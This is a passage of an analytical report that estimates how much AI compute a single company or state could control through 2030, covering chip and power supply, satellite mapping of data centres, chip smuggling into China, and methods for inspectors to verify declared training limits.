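The argument depends on the gap between the two growth rates, for which there are only a few years of data. It also assumes the rest of the world's chips are available, although many are used to rank posts and ads or to serve customers with long contracts. Leading developers would have to outbid those users. Epoch AI reports that chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause, so developers may already be bidding chips away from other users.

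The joint share is too high to use as a bound on a single actor. OpenAI alone had about 9% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If its share grows by a third each year, it will reach 20% in late 2028, about a year later than in Dean's forecast.

### Limits from power, chips and capital

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers had the money. It estimated the supply of each input, assigned part of it to one developer, and converted the result into FLOP:

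| Limit | Available for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

The overall conclusion was that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the tightest limit. The estimated limits from training data and from delays between chips had wider ranges, mostly at higher values. A bound on hardware doesn't need to include the data limit, because an actor short of text could still run its chips on repeated or synthetic data.

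Epoch AI based its estimate of how much compute one developer could use for training on the largest fleet at the start of 2024. That fleet was Google's, with an estimated 0.4 to 1.4 million H100e out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, or about a third. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the fleet could work on training. It reasoned that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it, so if training compute quadruples every year, four units can train the next model for each unit that serves last year's. Multiplying the one-third share by 80% gives one developer 26% of the world's compute for training, with a range of 16% to 40%.

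This 26% share is high as a forecast. Google owned a quarter of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers that year. If Google did the same, only 12.5% would remain, and experiments would take much of that. But 26% works as a ceiling, because Google could assign about that much to a single run if it stopped everything else.

The study's central estimate for power already looks too low. Epoch AI projected about 30 GW for all American AI data centres in 2030, of which one developer could use 8 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that builds on AI 2027, estimates the world total at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and projects 370 GW by 2031, with a little under 70% of it in the United States. OpenAI alone plans for as much power in 2030 as Epoch AI projected for the whole country. Epoch AI called its growth assumption arguably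 conservative, and the top of its range, 45 GW for a single developer, exceeds every announced plan cited here.

The same is true of chips. The study's median for one run was 100 million H100e. If that is 26% of the world stock, the stock would be about 385 million in 2030. It would grow from 120 million at the end of 2027 to that level by the end of 2029 even if growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year.

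Europe 2031 looks further up the supply chain, at the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. It expects about 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips drawing 390 to 430 GW from 2026 onwards, just above its forecast. It expects annual growth in power to fall from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If chips do about 28% more computing per watt each year, 1.25-fold growth in power means 1.6-fold growth in H100e, and a developer that had run out of headroom could grow no faster than that.

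Epoch AI's study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies now spend on that scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and forecasts $720–740 billion for the full year. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) that Google's parent company, Alphabet, alone expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

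But these companies are running out of cash to reinvest. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its results. Bank of America forecasts that the largest cloud companies will have up to $1.16 trillion of capital spending in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Further growth at this pace therefore depends on lenders and shareholders, who can withdraw their support in less time than it takes to build a factory or power station.

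### A range for 2030

The next table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and applies a constant growth rate for five years. The last column assumes that a developer with a 20% share uses its whole fleet for one 100-day run at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Yearly growth of the stock | World stock, end of 2030 | Fleet at 10% share | Fleet at 20% share | Fleet at 40% share | Run at 20% share (FLOP) |
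|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75-fold | 330 million | 33 million | 66 million | 130 million | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.25-fold | 1.15 billion | 115 million | 230 million | 460 million | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 3-fold | 4.9 billion | 490 million | 970 million | 1.9 billion | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Varying the growth rate changes the result 15-fold, while varying the share changes it only fourfold, so a bound for 2030 depends more on the chip industry than on which developer leads. The bottom row is implausible because of the power it would require. Even if chips keep becoming 28% more efficient each year, 4.9 billion H100e would need around 2,100 GW, while all American power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW. The middle row would need about 500 GW, which is more than Europe 2031 predicts. A cautious analyst could use the middle row as a ceiling on the total stock and 40% as a ceiling on one actor's share,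 which gives that actor 460 million H100e and about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### What would show that the forecast is wrong

OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2026, if the company publishes it again, will be the most direct test of whether its share of world compute is rising. With a world stock of 53 million H100e, about 4.3 GW would mean its share had not changed since 2025, and about 6.6 GW would mean a share of 14%, in line with Dean's forecast. Only capacity in operation counts. Air Street Press separates chips that are deployed, being installed and only announced, and tracks the gigawatts that developers have under contract. If contracts keep growing but deployed chips do not, the leaders' share is rising more slowly than their announcements suggest. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

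Spending gives an earlier signal of whether the developers' share is rising. OpenAI's compute bill is on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's bill for the first half was 3.8 times what it was a year earlier, while capital spending at the four big cloud and internet companies has nearly doubled. As long as this gap persists, the developers' share is probably rising. If their bills grow no faster than the industry's spending, the share has stopped rising, unless they are paying much less per chip.

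Chip ownership needs to be tracked separately, because the largest owner may be able to redirect more chips than the largest developer uses. The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips rose in 2024 and 2025 and may still be growing. They accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, up from slightly over 50% in the quarter ending in January 2026, although Nvidia may have defined the group differently in the two quarters.

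SpaceX could change the ranking of owners. Finance.ua reports that it plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, after $88.1 billion in 2026. Dean had assumed about $100 billion for xAI by 2027 and a 9% share of the world's chips. If SpaceX raises the money and finds enough power, it could buy almost as much compute in 2027 as Google. Whether that makes SpaceX or one of its tenants the largest actor will depend on who can end the leases, and how quickly.

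## What can be seen from outside, and what the count misses

An analyst can count the world's AI chips from sales figures and company filings. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the analyst can also find them in satellite images and building permits, estimate the chips in each, and add up the estimates. Subtracting that total from the number of chips sold gives a ceiling on undeclared compute, meaning chips or sites missing from the records that a regulator or treaty partner relies on.

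### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI looks for sites in company announcements, news reports, older databases and social media. After its researchers read that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

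Cooling equipment is the most useful of these, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that analysts want to know a site's power first and often have little other evidence of it. The calculation is

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

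where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the capacity of one unit, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

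Most results are less exact. Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the values it could compare them with, but it had already tuned the model on some of those values. Another analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

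Permits provide a separate check. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of backup generators and their capacity. Developers often install enough to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres backup capacity increasingly falls well short of that. An upper bound should therefore not rely on generator capacity alone.

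The last step is to estimate the number of chips from a site's power, as in the estimate of OpenAI's fleet. This usually requires assuming that the site holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

### Stargate Abilene, step by step

Images show that land clearing at OpenAI's Abilene campus began at the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers, rectangular units with 24 fans each, and OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering racks of GB200s. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI judged from an image of 26 September that the first two buildings were probably fully operational. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, dates the first 200 megawatts to the same month.

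In March 2026 all eight buildings at the Abilene site had roofs, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) could not confirm that the last four were running. It estimated the site's capacity at 421 megawatts of IT power and 509,000 H100 equivalents. Counting every roofed building as running would have doubled that estimate. Using images up to late July, Epoch AI now puts the completed site at 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100 equivalents.

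Epoch AI had six estimates of the site's power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The table applies that range to all eight buildings and assumes a constant ratio of IT power to facility power and a constant number of H100e per megawatt.

| Facility power per building | Facility power, eight buildings | IT power | Chips |
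|---|---|---|---|
| 139 megawatts (lowest) | 1,112 megawatts | 779 megawatts | 0.96 million H100e |
| 147 megawatts (chosen) | 1,176 megawatts | 824 megawatts | 1.02 million H100e |
| 190 megawatts (highest) | 1,520 megawatts | 1,065 megawatts | 1.32 million H100e |

The chosen value is near the bottom of the range, so the site could hold 5% fewer chips than the central estimate or 29% more. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, which is equivalent to 1.01 million H100e. The close match is weak support, since some of the six estimates may use the same reported chip numbers.

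An estimate of a site's power based on a single permit can be far too low. Cleanview found permit documents for gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, less than a third of what the campus's eight buildings can draw. The campus also takes power from the grid.

One of Epoch AI's figures for Abilene is probably mislabelled. Its ownership data lists 590 megawatts of IT power at the site in March 2026, while the site's page lists 421. Four buildings at 147 megawatts each make 588, so the higher figure is almost certainly facility power. Epoch AI derived a ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt from that figure, and the correct ratio for IT power would then be about 1,210. Applied to the capacity CoreWeave added in 2025, the new ratio would give a fleet of about 840,000 H100e, which is 8% above Epoch AI's estimate, rather than 14% below it as with the old ratio. It would also raise the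 figure for Abilene's first two buildings in autumn 2025 from 207,000 H100e to about 250,000.

### How much of the world the maps cover

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The dataset includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one at the time. By comparing their total with chip production and sales, Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Their coverage was better for the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but they still found only about half of them.

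Epoch AI's map started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15% of all chips delivered. A year later the map included 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that on 6 November 2026 it covered 45% of the AI compute running worldwide (90% interval 30% to 78%).

The central value fits the sales data. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the 96 sites would hold 15 million H100e, which implies a world total of 34 million in operation. That falls between the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 and the roughly 53 million they were on course to have sold by the end of 2026, some of which would still be waiting for installation.

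The missing half is probably made up mostly of smaller sites, since very large ones attract news coverage and are easy to see. But twenty data centres of just under 100 megawatts each could together hold as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Some big buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Outside the United States, analysts often have no permits to work from.

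### Tenants, workloads and owners

Even a complete map of the buildings would not show who controls the chips. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, according to *OpenAI Stargate*, an article by Epoch AI. The buildings would look much the same with either tenant. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, control of about 280,000 H100e changed hands without any visible change to the site.

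Cooling equipment visible in images indicates the most power a site can use, but Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a building is running, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires records or access from the operator.

The beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately controls an asset, can be even harder to identify. The name on a permit may belong to a developer, a landlord or a company created for one project. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a study by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. The study found that purchases through shell companies were the largest category among the routes by which restricted chips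 reached China.

Ownership also matters when an analyst treats a country as one actor, because the company that runs a data centre may answer to a foreign government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and records who operated each one, meaning who ran the building or sold cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for compute. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, though the study probably missed many projects in China.

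The study found no operator for 36% of the value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. Its data also end in the third quarter of 2024. Chip makers have since sold more than half of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76% of world capacity over which the American government might claim legal authority. The 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centres, not AI chips. Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of AI supercomputer performance is in the United States. Using that figure and the 56% share for AI projects would raise the total to about 89%.

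Legal authority over an operator is weaker than control of its chips. The US government's ability to direct a company's data centre abroad would depend on the company's cooperation, the host government and existing agreements. A bound on the compute the United States could control as a single actor should therefore start with the chips on American soil, and add those abroad only under a stated assumption about whether the government could requisition them.

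### The most that could be missing

The two counts can be combined in a simple balance:

**chips produced − chips located − chips retired or in stock = the most that could be unaccounted for**

At the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's map covered about 2.5 million of them, and perhaps 4 million had not yet started running. Without a figure for retired chips, the balance leaves 13.5 million H100e. (Setting retirements to zero is the cautious choice, because it makes the ceiling higher.)

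Most of that remainder has a known owner. It includes nearly all of Google's chips, which Epoch AI can estimate from the supply chain without finding the buildings that house them. If every chip with a named owner counts as located, only about 3 million H100e are left. A regulator that accepts the big companies' accounts can use 3 million as the ceiling, but a treaty partner that does not accept them needs to see the buildings and would have to start from something closer to 13.5 million.

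Subtracting chips in stock also requires some trust. A chip that has not started up may be in its buyer's warehouse or may have been diverted, so an inspector should subtract only stock that someone has checked. Stock can also be large enough to matter. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that some 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips would add about 600,000 H100e to China's compute soon after their release.

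The remainder is very sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between large numbers. If chip makers had sold 10% more than Epoch AI estimates, and the named owners had bought none of the extra chips, the remainder would rise from 3 million to 5 million. Epoch AI once double counted Oracle's chips, which inflated the remainder by about a million.

Even an exact remainder would overstate what any one actor holds, because it is spread across dozens of owners. An actor would have to own or secretly control all of them to combine it into a single fleet.

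### Smuggled chips in China

Nvidia chips smuggled into China are the largest documented case of undeclared compute. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

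Epoch AI built two estimates from different evidence. One uses indictments and press investigations outside China into chips that left the legitimate supply chain. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, both still allegations, account for nine-tenths of that computing power. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. In the second, according to Bloomberg, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

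Some of these chips may never have reached China, while other smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detected between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a simplified calculation, if 130,000 of the alleged H100e arrived, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

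The second estimate is based on sellers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that such sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. The full model gives 169,000 for 2024.

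| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
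| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

The combined interval is narrower than either model's own interval because Epoch AI averages the two models, so a high draw from one is often offset by a lower draw from the other. This narrowing assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, but both models depend on what journalists and prosecutors could find, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. A cautious ceiling would use the resale model's 2.3 million. The last two rows of the table are also not independent checks, because Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

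CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

SemiAnalysis has since published a higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, it estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China in recent years. As with OpenAI's gigawatts, the number of chips this implies depends on what the power figure includes. Tom's Hardware divides it by the rated power of the chips alone and gets 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which would be 2.1 million or 3.8 million H100e respectively. If the 1.5 GW also covers servers and networking, it corresponds to 1.0 million H100e of Hoppers or 1.8 million H100e of Blackwells. SemiAnalysis has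 not published the number of chips or the mix of models, and its estimate may include chips smuggled in 2026.

Counts of proven transactions are far lower. In one set of Chinese purchasing records, C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade records for 2022 to 2025, it found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had passed through other Asian countries. C4ADS counts only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so its totals are minimums.

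Nvidia disputes that smuggling is significant and, based on recent court cases, puts diversion at less than 0.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Half of one percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be 100,000 H100e. The alleged cases already total nearly three times that, and court cases leave out smuggling that nobody caught.

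### Why the smuggled chips are not one fleet

The median estimate of 660,000 H100e is slightly more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but the chips went to many buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

Tom's Hardware reports an allegation that, in the Supermicro case, $510 million of the servers reached a single Chinese technology company. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100e. They could complete a training run of 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Under the same conditions, all 660,000 H100e together could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 20 times as large.

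Some Chinese developers have large groups of restricted chips. The nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs studied six models that four Chinese companies have released since April 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. The researchers recovered traces of these numbers and matched them to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When they tested the method on 24 models whose hardware is publicly known, it was right every time.

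The study estimates that two of the models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. It values some of the clusters at $200–300 million, which implies about 2,900 to 4,300 chips at roughly $70,000 each. That would be 7,000 to 11,000 H100e, less than 2% of the median estimate for smuggled compute. The traces also don't show where the chips were, and the developers may have rented them legally abroad.

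If the actor is the Chinese state, a cautious bound should include all 2.3 million H100e, because a government with the power to requisition chips could in principle collect them from every buyer. The bound should also allow time for officials to find, move and connect the chips.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A company in Shenzhen can therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

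The balance includes these chips, because they have known owners and often stand in known buildings. An analyst goes wrong by assigning them to the country where they are or to the company that bought them. A single campus can make a large difference. Epoch AI lists a 473-megawatt site in Johor, Malaysia, as the fifth-largest AI data centre by power that it has found. Filled with Blackwells, the site would hold about 570,000 H100e, close to the median estimate for smuggling. Public images cannot show how much of it, if any, Chinese companies rent.

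Import records give a rough ceiling for one country. Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells, that is between 275,000 and about 690,000 H100e. Megaspeed imported chips for data centres in Malaysia, so adding this figure to the smuggling estimate could double-count the chips it allegedly diverted.

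A bound on what a Chinese developer can train should include rented chips, although the developer can rely on them less than on chips at home for a long training run. SemiAnalysis points out that American authorities can monitor rented chips and may be able to cut off access to them. They have no such control over a smuggled chip once it is running in China.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each chip from its first sale and require an update whenever either changed. In the Megaspeed case, comparing import records with equipment on site revealed a gap of 50,000 chips. A registry would allow the same comparison for every large buyer. Several bills would require some form of chip tracking.

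Inspectors could then estimate the missing share from a random sample. Suppose a registry listed the 3 million H100e without a publicly named owner, and inspectors looked for 1,000 of those chips, chosen at random. If they could not find 220 of them, the missing share would be between 19% and 25% with 95% confidence, or about 580,000 to 740,000 H100e. This is much narrower than Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The sample would not show where the missing chips had gone, and some might only be broken or wrongly recorded.

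Labels and paperwork can be false. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants misled auditors about which servers were on site. A location check is harder to fool because it tests the chip itself. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also slow the reply from a nearby chip.

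Seeing a chip on a network is not enough to locate it. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted B300s, a newer Blackwell model, in the network of state-owned China Telecom, but could not tell where they physically were. Nvidia has said it is working on a location tool but had not released one by October 2026.

Location checks would probably cover only chips sold after a start date, unless older chips could be updated. This gap matters less each year because the stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock reaches 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, chips sold before 2026 will make up only 38% of it.

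Neither a registry nor a location check would reveal who rents a chip over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs "know your customer" rules, like those that require banks to identify their clients. With the resulting records, an analyst could count rented chips in the user's total instead of the owner's.

### Training over scattered machines

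Small groups of chips in many places would matter more if their owners could train one model together over the public internet. Developers have done this only on a small scale. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models at the time. The largest active network it found had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre.

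These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both trends continued, internet-scale training would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough chips to keep growing so quickly. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, a twenty-fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

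According to modelling from 2026, limiting the size of each computing cluster does not by itself cap the size of a training run, so a rule that relies on monitoring large data centres cannot cover every model. Evidence from 2025 suggests that such a rule could already miss a run of 10²³ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be more than a hundred times larger than any that developers had completed over the internet by then.

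## Verifying a stated limit with the operator's cooperation

A company or state that has agreed to cap its training runs can let inspectors enter its data centres, read its records and attach instruments to its chips. The inspectors have to establish that the declared chips did only what their operator declared, and that the operator has no significant number of undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into four checks: that the declared work really ran, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

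An operator who wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the chance of detection depends on the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden sites. The operator would build a hidden site, and better instruments at the declared sites would not raise the 20% risk of discovery. A complete list of the world's chips would also be inadequate by itself, because it would not show what the chips were doing.

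Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. An operator could also combine small violations at known sites with small violations at hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each check's limit at half the overall limit.

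Inspectors would look for hidden chips mainly with the chip balance and location checks. For known chips, they need other methods, some of which already exist.

### Records and people

Cloud companies keep records of chip use so they can bill their customers. For each customer, a provider knows the type of chip, the chip-hours, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of oversight by readiness and puts these records in the top category, "currently deployable".

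*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit based on the records. Twice a year, each provider would apply the hardware formula to each customer's chips and report the total FLOP to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to an accredited auditor. For a customer who rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the provider would report about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. This total is only an upper bound on the customer's largest run at that provider, since the chip-hours may have been split among hundreds of small jobs.

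Billing records identify an account, but the account holder may be acting for someone else. Know-your-customer checks would require the provider to find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it plans to use the chips for. An auditor could then see that three accounts belong to one actor, or that a local company is controlled by a foreign parent company.

Ansari rates these checks slightly lower, as "near-term", because providers would have to coordinate. If the same customer rented 5,000 H100s from each of four providers, each provider would report 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only an authority that received all four reports could calculate the total of 6.2 × 10²⁵. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

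These records would cover most of the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, but much less of Google's or Meta's. They would also show changes that satellite images don't. For example, a billing audit of SpaceX in mid-2026 would have shown that Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1, though the auditor would also have needed the contract to learn when SpaceX could take the chips back.

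Employees can reveal what a customer's stated purpose leaves out, including who gives the orders. Large developers have many employees. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many people who build data centres or work for suppliers. A formal whistleblower programme could let staff see parts of their employer's declarations and offer rewards for reporting false ones. It could also include regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors.

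Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Both methods need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against an operator that confined a secret project to a few loyal people. Keeping a project that small will become easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering. National intelligence agencies can work without the operator's consent, though other countries would find it hard to check their findings.

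### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, an inspector works out how many chip-hours a data centre had available and checks whether the declared workloads add up to that number. Take a site with 10,000 H100s over 90 days:

1. The site had 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.
2. The declared workloads cover 95%, or 20.5 million.
3. The remaining 1.08 million chip-hours equal 500 chips running for the whole period, or the whole site running for four and a half days.
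4. At 40% utilisation and the H100's dense 16-bit rate, those hours could hold a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the hidden run could reach 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 16-bit figure is about 1/300 of the estimate for Grok 4.

A hidden site of the same size could complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, twenty times what the declared site could do in its unexplained hours. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites might fail to find a data centre smaller than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

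The largest source of error is misreported utilisation during the declared hours. Suppose the operator reports that its declared training ran at 30% utilisation when it reached 40%. The work then needed only three-quarters of the reported time, which frees 5.1 million chip-hours for a hidden run of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is nearly five times the compute available in the unexplained 5%. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether declared workloads ran more slowly than they should have. An inspector would have to predict the best utilisation for a given workload on a given cluster, which they list as an unsolved problem.

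A margin that is harmless at one site can be too large for a whole fleet. Five percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100 equivalents, enough for 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or half the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI could have used those chips for one training run only if it had linked spare chips at many sites. A developer can also save a half-trained model and resume later, so inspectors should add up the unexplained hours over years instead of starting from zero each quarter.

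The records for this method exist today, but they come from the operator. An inspector who doesn't trust these records needs independent evidence that the declared work ran and that nothing else did.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

An inspector can test a declaration by repeating a random segment of a training run. The operator hands over the model as it was at the start of the segment, the data and the code. The inspector runs the same calculation on trusted chips and compares the result with the model the operator saved at the end of the segment.

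Only a small sample is necessary. If a share *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 5% of the records are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false one, however long the run was. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance even if only 0.1% of the records were false.

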